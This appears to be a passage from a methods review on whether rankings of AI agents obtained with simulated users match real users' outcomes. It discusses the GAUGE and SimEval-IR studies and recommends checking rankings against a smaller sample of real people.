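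Other studies have more agents or clearer answers but don't compare their results with real users' success. In *GAUGE*, a model judge's scores ranked 25 customer service agents almost the same way as the benchmark's own rewards, with a correlation of 0.94. Simulating the user with another company's model barely changed the correlation (0.93). But when two agents were nearly equal, the judge preferred the one with the lower reward 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for agents that were far apart. The rewards came from conversations with simulated users, so they can't show which agent real people would have done better with.

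*SimEval-IR* (2026) tested simulated users of search engines. On four datasets, the simulated users that considered whether a result was relevant ranked ten search systems in nearly the same order as stored relevance judgments did, with Kendall correlations of at least 0.77. Measures of how realistically the simulated users searched were only moderately related to how well they ranked the systems. Relevance judgments don't record whether a user found what they needed, and clicking on search results is a much simpler task than explaining a problem to an agent.

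None of these studies provides all the evidence needed to show that results with simulated users hold for real people. Kantharuban and Mueller say they did not test whether better-calibrated success rates preserve the ranking of agents. Their human conversations, like those in both τ-bench studies, involved only one agent, so they produced no ranking to compare with one from simulated users.

A tester can collect some of the missing evidence without repeating the whole benchmark with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends comparing all the agents with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The tester should report whether the agents rank in the same order. A small sample will confirm only large gaps. If the tester can't recruit enough people to tell two agents apart, the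 report should list them as tied, even if one consistently ranks higher with simulated users.
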